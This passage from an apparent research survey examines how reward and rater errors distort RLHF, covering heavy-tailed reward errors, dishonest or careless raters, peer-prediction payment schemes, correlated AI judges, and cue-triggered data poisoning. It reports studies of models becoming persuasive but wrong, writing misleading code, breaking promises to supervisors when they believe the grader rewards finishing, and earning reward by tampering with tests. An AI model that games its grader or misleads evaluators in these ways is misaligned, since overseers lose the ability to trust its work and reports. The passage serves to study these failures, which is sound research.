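| Answer overrated by | KL cost if q = 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL cost if q = e^(−t) (light tail) |
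|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 0.002 | 1.0 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty for the extra reward falls almost to zero. In the second row, the policy changes only one answer in 10,000, so the true value of its answers stays about the same. With the light tail, the penalty stays close to 1 and still works.

Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, the policy can reach any level of true value as the penalty weakens, provided true value has no upper limit. Both conditions on the errors matter. In one of their examples, the errors are light-tailed and average zero but depend on true value. True values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is wrong only for answers within one standard deviation of the average. Errors inflate some of these answers' rewards so much that they get nearly all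 the highest scores, so the average true value of the selected answers never exceeds 1, however strict the selection.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text with extreme scores. Using the best text they found in 1% of answers would have added about 13 units of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. They therefore suspect that the decline in the OpenAI experiments came from errors that depend on true value, although a stronger search might find heavier tails.

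Raters who choose between two buttons can't make an error of 10,000. Errors of that size would have to come from the reward model's scores for text unlike anything the raters saw. Capping the reward prevents this failure, but Kwa and colleagues warn that a cap can cause its own errors where real stakes are extreme. For example, a stock-trading agent with a capped reward would ignore the difference between a large loss and a ruinous one.

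### Harmful, benign and helpful errors

How much damage an error does also depends on what the policy does at the start. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which answers become more likely during policy-gradient training, the family of reinforcement learning methods that includes GRPO. The policy gives each answer a logit, an internal score that it converts into a probability. The logit of answer y changes at the rate

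π(y) · A(y) · ‖φ(y)‖² + sum over all other answers z of π(z) · A(z) · ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩.

Here π(y) is the current probability of the answer, and the advantage A(y) is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. φ(y) is a list of numbers representing the answer's features, ‖φ(y)‖² is its squared length, and ⟨φ(z), φ(y)⟩ measures how similar two answers are. An answer gains if its reward is above average and loses if it is below, and this effect is stronger for answers the policy gives more often. Similar answers also raise or lower each other.

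Shang and colleagues use this equation to sort reward errors by their effect on training:

| Error in the reward | Effect |
|---|---|
| Wrong score that is still below the policy's average at the start | Usually benign, unless the answer is the best one |
| Wrong score for an answer the starting policy almost never gives | Benign for a limited time |
| Bad answer scored above the best one | Harmful, since the policy may settle on it |
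| Common bad answer scored above the average but below the best | Harmful, since it can delay learning |
| Common mediocre answer scored very low | Can help, by steering the policy towards better answers |

The last kind of error can help. Suppose the starting policy gives the best answer (reward 1) 1% of the time, a mediocre one (reward 0.8) 20% of the time, and bad ones (reward −1) otherwise. The average reward is −0.62. If the answers have no features in common and each feature list has length 1, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the best answer's at only 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer most of the time. If raters wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1, its logit would fall slightly, and only the best answer would gain.

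Shang and colleagues prove that the delay caused by a mediocre answer can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. The delay is shorter, or absent, if the two answers have similar features. Harsh raters might therefore sometimes speed up training by underrating passable answers, while raters who overrate common bad answers can slow it down.

The same thing happened when Shang and colleagues trained a real language model, with 1.7 billion parameters, to follow instructions such as "start the answer with a verb" two at a time. When one instruction was much easier and the model earned half the reward for each, it sometimes learned only the easier one. Rewarding only answers that followed both could teach it both. When the two were about equally easy at the start, either reward tended to work.

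The guarantee for rare answers weakens quickly as training continues. It holds only if their combined starting probability is below a limit, and when the feature lists have length 1, each extra unit of training time lowers that limit by a factor of about 22,000. This fits the example of the worthless answers, which did little harm in samples of 16 but ruined samples of 1,000. The theory also assumes that rewards lie between −1 and 1, so it doesn't cover heavy-tailed errors.

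It also simplifies the setup to a single prompt with a finite list of answers, and uses a linear policy instead of a neural network. It assumes training takes infinitely small steps in exactly the right direction, with no sampling noise or KL penalty.

The classification suggests a better way to test reward models. Ordinary accuracy counts every wrong ranking as a mistake. Shang and colleagues' harm-aware accuracy doesn't count a wrong ranking as a mistake if the worse answer scores below the policy's average reward, because training would make that answer less likely anyway. They tested both measures by training each of four small language models with 13 different reward models, using another reward model's scores as the true scores.

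Harm-aware accuracy was usually better than ordinary accuracy at predicting which reward model would produce the largest improvement. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to likely answers didn't consistently help. Both measures were much less predictive when the researchers calculated them on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, instead of the training prompts. A reward model's accuracy on a standard test set is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform in training.

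### Answers that persuade the evaluator

Training can also lead people to make more mistakes, by producing answers that are harder to judge. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared people's judgements of two language models before and after RLHF. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its choice, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

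| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF | Rise in approval of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 6.0 points |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% | 9.4 points |
| Programming, two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 14.3 points |

The share of correct answers hardly rose. The trained reading model supported wrong choices with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and often passed all the evaluators' tests even when it was wrong. The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and ran slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the true reward instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people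 far less often.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a serious objection to this experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They report that the training software cut passages to about a tenth of their average length. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the passage, so it could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

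Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two reading experiments, but gave both models the full passages, used a newer language model and made a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they found no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they kept the newer model but went back to giving it shortened passages and giving the reward model no passage, accuracy barely improved. The reward still didn't rise at the expense of accuracy, so the original result may also depend on the older model or other details. They did not repeat the human evaluations or the programming experiment, in which the software cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

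*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a longer version of the critique, includes a reply from the original researchers, who defend the setup as realistic. They say that people with little time can't check a long source for every answer, and that many companies can't afford to train on long texts.

The evaluators approved more wrong answers, so the experiment shows that a model can become more persuasive without becoming more accurate. But the experiment is poor evidence of how often ordinary RLHF has this effect, because the reading model usually had no way to find the right answer and no reward for doing so. The result is most relevant where raters can't check the facts either, such as when they have three minutes to judge an answer to a specialist question.

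*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers got the top rating from the evaluator, 48% more than before. In a simulated marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims, used more vague or empty language, and misled more often with literally true statements.

### Models that aim at the grader

A model might also learn to aim for whatever it believes its grader rewards. On most tasks this looks the same as doing what the developer wants, because the grader usually rewards the intended behaviour. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues distinguished the two by changing what a model believes about its grader (*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, 2026).

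Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 reasoning model, without safety training, from different points in one reinforcement learning run. They trained one copy of each version on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents describing a grader who rewards finishing the task and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. They trained a second copy on documents that reversed these preferences. In the test, each copy had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and then needed that tool to complete a coding task.

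| Version of o3 | Broke its promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 points to 78. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar change. Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, in 14 sets of coding tasks. Versions from late in training sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leaders or European law. When the conflict did not involve the grader, the models' choices changed much less over training.

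They then tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, before and after other researchers trained it with a reward it could earn by tampering with the tests for its code. Changing which style the grader supposedly preferred moved the model's choices towards that style by an average of 33 percentage points before that training and 86 points after it, although the invented documents never mentioned tampering. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 points to 15.

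The o3 results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the invented documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the grader in those documents was automatic. If a model treated human raters the same way, it would follow any mistake it could predict, including mistakes that no label in its own training had rewarded.

### Why an early error rate goes out of date

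An error rate measured before training is an average over the starting policy's answers. Training then makes overrated answers more common, as the formula for the optimal policy shows. Suppose the reward model scores 1% of the starting policy's answers 2 points too high, and all answers would otherwise score the same. With the same reward model, those overrated answers make up 36% of the trained policy's output at β = 0.5 and 97% at β = 0.25.

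This calculation assumes the reward model stays the same, but developers who collect new labels during training also depend on how well people judge the new answers. Suppose evaluators still approve 90% of correct answers, but their approval of wrong ones rises from 41% to 65%, as in the first reading experiment. Their discrimination index J falls from 0.49 to 0.25, so their labels carry a weaker signal even though the people and the instructions are the same.

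When a model tries to satisfy its grader, a low grader error rate on the model's current answers can be misleading. Both late copies of o3 came from the same saved version, and whether they usually kept their promise depended on what they believed about the grader.

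## Can dishonest raters steer the model?

Dishonest raters can change what a model learns, and the size of their effect depends on what they want. A rater who only wants to finish quickly mostly adds noise, but one who wants the model to share their tastes can gain influence by exaggerating. A saboteur can concentrate false labels on topics that have few honest ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that incentives therefore shape the data before anyone trains a reward model.

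### Saving effort

A careless rater may judge some pairs properly and toss a coin on the rest. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, use this as their model of low effort. If the rater judges a share η of the pairs carefully, and careful raters would give answer y1 a share P of the votes, the recorded share is

P′ = ηP + (1 − η)/2.

Guessing at random on a fraction 1 − η of pairs has the same effect as flipping labels at random at a rate of (1 − η)/2. Guessing on 20% of pairs therefore does as much harm as a 10% flip rate, and collecting more labels can make up for that harm.

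Careless labels no longer cancel out when raters share a shortcut. Suppose hurried raters always pick the longer answer because it is easy to spot. In the table, 20% of labels are careless and the better answer is the shorter one.

| Share for the better answer if everyone is careful | If careless raters guess | If careless raters pick the longer answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 64% |
| 73% | 68% | 58% |
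| 60% | 58% | 48% |
| 50% (equally good) | 50% | 40% |

Guessing never puts the worse answer ahead, but the shortcut does whenever careful raters would give the better answer less than 62.5% of the votes. In the last row, the reward model learns a preference for length that no rater has.

Raters can also take the same shortcut by asking a chatbot. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid crowd workers to summarise texts, recorded their keystrokes and ran a classifier on the summaries. They estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The share may be different for comparisons, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary.

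A chatbot's labels carry its biases even when they look careful. One such bias is the preference for sycophantic answers that Bharadwaj and colleagues found in AI judges. If people were evenly split and 30% of labels came from a chatbot that chose the sycophantic answer 80% of the time, that answer's share of the labels would rise from 50% to 59%. If β is 0.1 and the two answers start out equally likely, the optimal policy would give the sycophantic answer 38 times as often as the other.

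### Lying to get a better model

A training method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model they like better by misreporting, whatever the other raters do. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that two existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof.

MaxMin-RLHF picks the policy that is best for whoever is worst off. Suppose answers differ in two features, detail and humour. Answer a has the features (1/2, 1/2), and answer b has (3/4, 0). An answer's worth to a rater is the sum of its features, each multiplied by the weight the rater gives it. Rater 1 cares only about detail, with weights (1, 0), and rater 2 cares equally about both, with weights (1/2, 1/2).

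| | Answer a | Answer b |
|---|---|---|
| Rater 1, honest | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Rater 2, honest | 0.5 | 0.375 |
| Lower of the two | **0.5** | 0.375 |
| Rater 1, pretending to have weights (1, −1) | 0 | 0.75 |
| Lower of the two after the lie | 0 | **0.375** |

With honest labels, the method chooses answer a, although rater 1 prefers b. She therefore labels as if humour annoyed her. Answer a now appears worth nothing to her, so the method switches to b. Her real return rises from 1/2 to 3/4, while rater 2's falls from 1/2 to 3/8.

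The other method maximises the total value for all raters. Suppose rater 2 instead cares only about humour, with weights (0, 1). Honest labels again lead to a, and the same lie again switches the choice to b. Rater 1 gains 1/4, rater 2 loses the whole 1/2, and the total falls from 1 to 3/4.

In theory, a single liar can do far more damage than this. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which the honest raters' mild preferences together only equal the strongest preference one person can report. The liar reports that maximum preference for a feature nobody cares about, and the method chooses a policy with almost no value for anyone. The liar gains only slightly. The case depends on one person being able to report a preference as strong as everyone else's combined, so the risk depends on how much a method lets raters exaggerate.

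### How much can comparisons exaggerate?

In a single comparison, a rater casts one vote whether they prefer an answer slightly or strongly. Their best strategy is to vote honestly for the answer they prefer.

Over many comparisons, a rater can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently than they honestly would. Suppose a rater prefers formal answers by 1 point and would honestly pick them in 73 of 100 pairs. If nine other raters are evenly split and label 100 pairs each, formal answers get 52.3% of the votes. If the rater picks them every time, they get 55%, so exaggerating roughly doubles the rater's influence. In an ordinary pooled fit, exaggerating can't do much more than this, because the rater still supplies only a tenth of the labels.

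Methods that estimate each rater's values separately, to respect individual differences, remove that limit and so can be easier to manipulate. Picking formal answers in 99 of 100 pairs implies a gap of 4.6 points, and picking them every time implies a gap with no upper bound unless the developer sets one.

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) similarly concludes that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule, equivalent to a separate vote on each issue, if raters can change only which answer they pick. But if they pick answers with some probability and can change that probability, they can steer the policy.

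When three or more answers compete, however, raters can gain just by changing which answer they pick. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) credits Siththaranjan and colleagues with showing that standard training can give annotators this incentive because it ranks answers by their average share of wins. In the earlier example of that rule, 60% of raters ranked the answers A, B, C, and 40% ranked them B, C, A. B won with an average of 70%, against 60% for A.

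If some of A's supporters falsely pick C over B, each of them lowers B's average without affecting A's. Once just over 20% of all raters do this, B's average falls below 60% and A wins. The same people would have no reason to lie in a direct comparison of A and B.

### What does protection against lying cost?

A strategyproof method gives raters no incentive to lie. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, such a method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible total value in the worst case, where k is the number of raters. With ten raters, that limit is a tenth, and unlimited data would not raise it.

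The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof rule must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A rule that involves chance must choose randomly among rules of these two kinds. Suppose rater 1 loves X and likes Y almost as much, while nine others love Y and get nothing from X. A rule that follows rater 1 picks X, for a total value of 1, when Y would have given nearly 10. Choosing between two fixed options fails just as badly when nobody likes either of them. Real disagreements are usually milder, so the theorem rules out a general guarantee but doesn't show how large the loss typically is.

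Taking the median offers some protection against dishonest raters when the choice has more structure, such as a numerical scale. Suppose five raters would honestly score an answer 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10. The mean is 5.2 and the median is 5. If the last rater reports 10 instead of 8, the mean rises to 5.6 but the median stays at 5. That rater could move the median only by reporting a score below 5, which would lower it.

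Kleine Buening and colleagues build a training method on this idea:

1. Estimate the weight each rater puts on each feature from that rater's comparisons, with a margin of error.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
3. Choose the policy that does best under the least favourable medians that the margins of error allow.

The method assumes that the model can set every feature independently. It turns each feature fully up if the median weight is positive and fully down if it is negative, so only the median's sign matters. A rater who wants more humour can't get it by exaggerating. If the median is positive, humour is already fully up, and if it is negative, a higher weight from that rater doesn't change the median.

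With limited data, estimation errors leave raters a small incentive to lie. The bound on what a rater can gain by lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover everything the model might do, including bad behaviour, because a lie could push the policy towards that behaviour.

These conditions are hard to meet. Real answers can't always be both more detailed and shorter, and in the example with answers a and b, the model had only two options. The method also needs enough labels from each rater to estimate that person's values.

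The median also doesn't account for how much people care. In the earlier Pell Grant example, mentioning the grant scores higher on average, but leaving it out scores higher by the median because a majority mildly prefer that. The guarantee that the method approaches the best policy as more raters join depends on the median approaching the average. That is reasonable when opinions are spread evenly around the average, but in a lopsided case like this one, the two remain different however many raters there are.

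### Paying for careful work

Pay can make raters more careful if the developer can tell careful work from guessing. The usual check is to have an expert label some of the same pairs, but Liu, Wang and colleagues show that this works poorly when the two answers in many pairs are close in quality. Suppose careful people, including the expert, choose the better answer 70% of the time. A careful rater then agrees with the expert on 58% of pairs, and a rater who guesses agrees on 50%. On three of four real preference datasets, even an ideal test would need about 100 to 500 checked pairs per rater. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the expert would have to relabel about 10% to 50% of a week's work.

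One proposal is to show raters some pairs twice and check whether they give the same answer. A rater who guesses will match their own earlier label half the time. If a careful rater does so 95% of the time, the two are easy to tell apart. But this assumes that the 70:30 split comes from differences between people. If each careful rater instead chooses the better answer 70% of the time, their two labels will agree on only 58% of pairs, and the advantage over the expert disappears.

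Consistency checks also don't catch a shared shortcut. A rater who always picks the longer answer, or the one that suits their politics, will match their own labels perfectly.

The form of the payment matters as well. With a fixed bonus for passing a test, raters have a reason to do just enough to pass, and more checks let them aim closer to the pass mark. Liu, Wang and colleagues measure how far a developer falls short of the result it would get if it could observe effort directly. For n checked pairs, this shortfall shrinks in proportion to

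- 1/√(n log n) with a fixed bonus,
- 1/n when pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed.

Increasing the number of checks from 100 to 400 cuts the shortfall by a little more than half with the bonus and by three quarters with proportional pay. These results come from theory and simulations that assume raters dislike risk and know how their effort affects their pay. Raters who don't know this may respond differently.

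Developers can also use gold items, whose correct labels they already know, to decide who gets a bonus. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* that a good gold item has a clear answer and looks like the ordinary ones. They looked for such items among the pairs a reward model was most confident about. In a test with 90 online annotators, those who answered every gold item correctly also did better on the other pairs. This difference was larger with realistic gold items than with ones that told the annotator which option to pick.

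The comparison shows that realistic items are better at identifying careful raters, but it doesn't measure whether a bonus makes anyone more careful. A rater who wants to shift the model's politics can also answer clear gold items honestly and lie only about contested items.

### Paying raters to agree

When there is no known answer, a developer can pay raters according to how their reports compare with other people's. The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever they agree, but this rewards them for guessing the common answer and discourages them from reporting expert knowledge. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, gives the example of a picture of an Iberian lynx. A player who recognises the species should write only "lynx", because the other player probably won't know it.

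Peer prediction, proposed in 2005, pays each person according to how well their report predicts someone else's. Under the Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted earn more. If raters predict that 20% of them will choose an answer and 30% do, that answer earns a bonus. People who hold an opinion tend to expect more agreement with it than others do, so an honest answer has the highest expected payment, provided everyone else is honest.

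Raters may find it more profitable to agree on a meaningless answer. Gao, Mao and colleagues (2014), in *Trick or Treat*, tested this in an online game. Players secretly received one of two sweets from a house that gave them out in unknown proportions, and then reported which they had. In one version, groups of three played 20 rounds, and each player's payment depended on another player's report:

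| Your report | Other player reports M&M's | Other player reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

A player earns the most by reporting honestly if the others do too. A player who has received M&M's expects $0.92 from reporting them and $0.67 from lying, because the others probably come from the same generous house and also hold M&M's. Honest groups earn $0.91 per round on average. But if everyone always reports M&M's, each player gets $1.50, and nobody can do better by changing their report alone.

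The players soon worked this out, and the share of groups in which everyone reported M&M's regardless of what they held rose from 8% to about 46%. Only about 5% of groups ended up honest. When players were paid a flat $0.90 a round, two thirds of them told the truth throughout. When the researchers changed the payments so that unanimous reports were unstable or paid badly, players mostly avoided them, but no group settled on honesty.

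The experiment made lying easy because players could see earlier reports, played repeatedly in small groups, and were told that false claims were acceptable. Honesty also took no effort, which favours flat pay, as Lehmann points out. Judging a long answer does take effort, so incentives could help more there.

Raters may drift towards an uninformative consensus without planning to. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) models people who form a graded impression of some work, can report only "high" or "low", and are paid for agreeing. If most people say "high", someone with a borderline impression does better by saying "high" too. That makes "high" more common, which gives the next borderline person more reason to say it. Under fairly general conditions, honest reporting is unstable and everyone ends up giving the same report.

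Later designs compare agreement on the same item with agreement across different items, so raters earn nothing extra by always giving the same answer. But *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) notes that people may still do better by coordinating on information that the designer did not intend them to use. For example, raters could all pick the longer answer. They would agree on every pair, and their choices would vary with which answer was longer, so they would be paid extra for using this shortcut.

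Lehmann reviewed more than 25 of these schemes and does not yet recommend using them, because evidence that they work is sparse and most are too complicated for participants to understand. Telling people that honesty will earn them the most, without explaining how, tends to work. In one study, people said they would donate 77% of their earnings when they didn't have to pay, and 47% after being told that honest answers would earn more. People who really had to pay gave 44%. But the promise is true only if everyone else is honest too, so it may deceive the participants.

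Lehmann considers it better to pay for accuracy if the developer can check even some of the answers. This favours using gold items wherever the specification determines the answer.

These payment schemes also assume that raters don't care how their answers are used, so they don't solve the problem of raters who want to steer the model. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) addresses that motive by adjusting raters' weights over time, aiming to make honest reports bring more influence or pay in the long run. A developer can find out who was right on factual questions, but such a scheme risks rewarding agreement with the majority on questions of taste.

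### Sabotage

Saboteurs can do more with fewer labels than careless raters can, because their false labels all point the same way. If honest raters would give the better answer a share P of the votes, a coordinated group that always picks the worse one draws level when it supplies

1 − 1/(2P)

of the labels on that kind of pair. This is 32% when P is 73% and only 9% when P is 55%. Random flips would have to reach 50% in both cases.

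Dishonest raters who target one topic may need only a small share of the whole dataset. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 honest comparisons concern one medical topic, and the better answers win 73% of them. Adding 460 false labels on that topic, less than half a per cent of the dataset, would cancel the honest raters' preference.

Xu and colleagues found in their experiments that flipping even 10% of labels did severe harm when the flips depended on features of the answers. They were simulating honest mistakes, but a dishonest rater could also flip labels in a pattern.

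Ordinary users could have the same kind of influence if a developer trains on their ratings. The users whose thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings went into the sycophantic GPT-4o update were not coordinating, so we can't use that episode to estimate the smallest organised group that could shift a model.

Adding honest data, the natural defence, can backfire. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned examples, which are associated with an unwanted behaviour. In their experiments, every poisoned example contained a cue, such as a particular name, that was missing from the clean ones.

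| What the model learned to do when the cue was present | Poisoned data only | With clean data added |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in German | 0% | 72% |
| Write like someone from the 19th century | 8% | 72% |
| Give misaligned answers | 7% | 16% |
| Misread a handwritten digit | 10% | 61% |

When the cue was absent, the behaviour stayed rare or was no more common than in the original model. In the German experiment, 5,000 poisoned examples had no effect until Clarke and colleagues added clean ones, and the effect was strongest with 100,000 clean examples. Training for longer on the poisoned examples alone did not produce the effect.

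They explain this with a simple regression. Suppose the model attributes a behaviour partly to the task and partly to the cue, with weights w_task and w_cue. The poisoned examples always contain both, so they require only that

w_task + w_cue = 1.

Training can meet this requirement by putting most of the weight on the task, in which case the behaviour doesn't appear on other tasks. Clean examples of the same task, without the cue or the behaviour, also require w_task = 0. All the weight then moves to the cue, which can trigger the behaviour on any task.

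The effect needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. It was strongest when the clean data closely resembled them, and unrelated data weakened it. One model learned to answer in German without any clean data when the poisoned dataset was large enough.

Clarke and colleagues trained on example answers and labelled images, not on comparisons, so their numbers may not hold for raters who compare answers, but the same effect could occur. If a group of raters reverses its labels only when a certain cue is present, honest labels on similar prompts without the cue would help the model learn when to apply the reversal. A developer could therefore train on a suspicious batch of labels alone, find no harm, and then cause harm by mixing the batch with good data.

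### How often do raters do this?

The best evidence of dishonesty is of raters cheating to save effort. One example is the crowd workers who used language models in 2023. For another, Liu, Cai and colleagues quote a Reddit user who claimed to have earned almost $2,000 on Outlier, a platform for AI training work. The user described people who "tried to cheat and scam the system" and lost their accounts. This is a single anonymous report, with no estimate of how common cheating was.

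The evidence on raters who push their own preferences is mainly theoretical. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a rater can benefit from lying, but they did not observe annotators doing it. Many paid annotators may not know how a company combines their labels, or care enough about the result to work it out. Users who rate a chatbot's political answers may care more. Labels don't record motives, so a sincere minority and a group of liars can look the same in the data.

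People coordinate when there is something to win. Charles Twardy, who worked on a forecasting project that scored surveys by peer prediction, reported in an online comment that a coordinated "attack" accounted for about a third of the surveys in one round. It would have changed some forecasts and won prizes, but the organisers discovered it. The participants were making forecasts rather than training an AI model.

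## Can more raters or better checks reveal the error?

Hiring more raters helps only against errors that differ from one rater to the next. If most people overlook the same flaw in an argument, a larger panel picks the flawed answer more reliably.

### How many raters is a panel worth?

Suppose n raters judge the same answers, each rater's errors have variance v, and any two raters' errors have a correlation of ρ. The error in the panel's average then has variance

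v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

The second term shrinks as the panel grows, but the first stays the same. Dividing v by this variance gives the number of independent raters who would be equally precise:

effective number of raters = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

If ρ is 0.3, ten raters are worth 2.7 independent ones and a hundred are worth 3.26. No panel can be worth more than 1/ρ independent raters, which is 3.33 here.

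Most measurements of ρ come from AI judges, because having many of them judge the same items is cheap. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. The judges all agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

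Choosing judges from different companies hardly helped, since the three most correlated pairs each combined judges from two different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation from 0.39 to 0.46. The Dawid-Skene algorithm, which weights each judge's votes by that judge's estimated error rates, got 70.7% of the items right, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote.

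Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) found in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* that more accurate judges can share more of their errors. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each chose the better answer in 91% to 93% of pairs, but when one was wrong, the others often were too.

| Panel of AI judges | Average error correlation | Judges | Effective number | Limit for any panel size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
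| Kohli: models from seven companies | 0.39 | 9 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 0.21 | 10 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three leading models | 0.56 | 3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six leading and five small models | 0.19 | 11 | 3.8 | 5.3 |

A panel with a higher effective number isn't always more accurate. On the same 400 pairs, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, and the majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time. The effective number describes how much averaging helps, but accuracy also depends on how good the judges are.

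Counting every vote as separate evidence also creates false confidence. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly tested whether one set of answers was significantly better than another, using 100 pairs of answers and ten judges. In 28% of the tests on one category of question, they found a significant difference when they counted all 1,000 votes separately but not when they counted each pair once.

*RoPoLL* (2026) reports even higher correlations among 13 AI judges, from 0.49 to 0.71. At those correlations, a panel of any size would be worth at most 1.4 to 2.0 independent judges. But these are correlations between scores, so they partly reflect agreement about real quality. The judges' errors may be less correlated, in which case a panel could be worth more.

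People seem to share fewer errors than AI judges do. Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters. This estimate is probably too high, because the reference answer was the majority view of the same people, so any mistake most of them made counted as correct.

### Agreement and correctness

High agreement shows that raters are responding to the same thing, which might be an answer's quality or only its length. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how label errors can hide model errors. Suppose human labels are right on 90% of items. A model that is always right agrees with 90% of the labels. A model that copies every human error and makes as many errors of its own also agrees with 90% of the labels, but it is right on only 80% of items. A developer who checked two such reward models against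 held-out human labels could not tell which one was always right.

A larger panel can even make an evaluation worse. Suppose systems A and B give different answers to 90 questions, and A is right every time. On 20 of these questions, the right answer is obvious, and each rater recognises it 90% of the time. On the other 70, the wrong answer is slightly more appealing, and each rater picks the right one 40% of the time. With one rater, A comes out ahead by 2 questions on average. But a majority of three independent raters is right 97% of the time on the obvious questions and 35% of the time on the misleading ones, so B comes out ahead by about 2.

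Resnick and colleagues prove that such reversals are possible, and that when a task has a right answer nobody can look up, no number of raters guarantees the score a system would get against that answer. Where there is no single right answer, they recommend scoring the system against one rater at a time and averaging the results, so that a 60:40 split doesn't count the same as a unanimous vote.

### What each error leaves in the data

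To find an error, a developer needs data in which it would produce a pattern that careful judgement would not.

| Kind of error | Visible trace | Check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater offset | One rater scores the same answers higher or lower than others do | Overlapping assignments | Compare within raters, or apply a Rasch correction |
| Rescaling | One rater's choices on the same pairs are more or less lopsided than others' | Overlapping assignments and repeated items | Estimate each rater's reliability |
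| Prompt-only shift | None in comparisons | None needed for a single reward | None needed for a single reward |
| Random flip | Raters contradict themselves, even on clear pairs | Repeated items | More labels or a corrected loss |
| No opinion | Raters contradict themselves, or abstain if they can | Repeated items and a "cannot judge" option | Drop the label or improve the question |
| Order effect | The answer in one position wins too often | The same pair in both orders | Average over both orders |
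| Framing effect | Scores change with the wording of the same request | Matched rewordings | Clearer instructions |
| Reversal | A rater gets clear items wrong far more often than chance | Gold items on every topic | Reverse the labels on that topic |
| Shared bias on a topic | Often none, and agreement may be high | Gold items from outside the pool of raters | Relabel the topic |
| Style bias | The version with more of a feature wins too often | Edited pairs that differ in one feature | Add training pairs in which that version loses |
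| Strategic misreport | Possibly a cluster of similar labels on one topic | Gold items, and comparisons between groups of raters | Limit each rater's share of a topic |

Some of these checks need only a few gold items. With ten, a rater who is right 80% of the time gets at least six correct in 97% of cases, while one who is right 20% of the time does so in fewer than 1%. But checking every rater this way on each of 20 topics takes 200 gold items per rater. A bias that all raters share is easier to test for, because the developer can pool their answers to one set of gold items.

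Small style biases take many comparisons to detect. If people choose the edited version of an answer 66% of the time when they should be indifferent, about 80 pairs will usually reveal the bias. If they choose it 53% of the time, it takes about 2,200 pairs to detect the bias four times out of five. Someone also has to decide that the feature shouldn't count, since a longer answer may really be clearer.

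### What two-way choices cannot show

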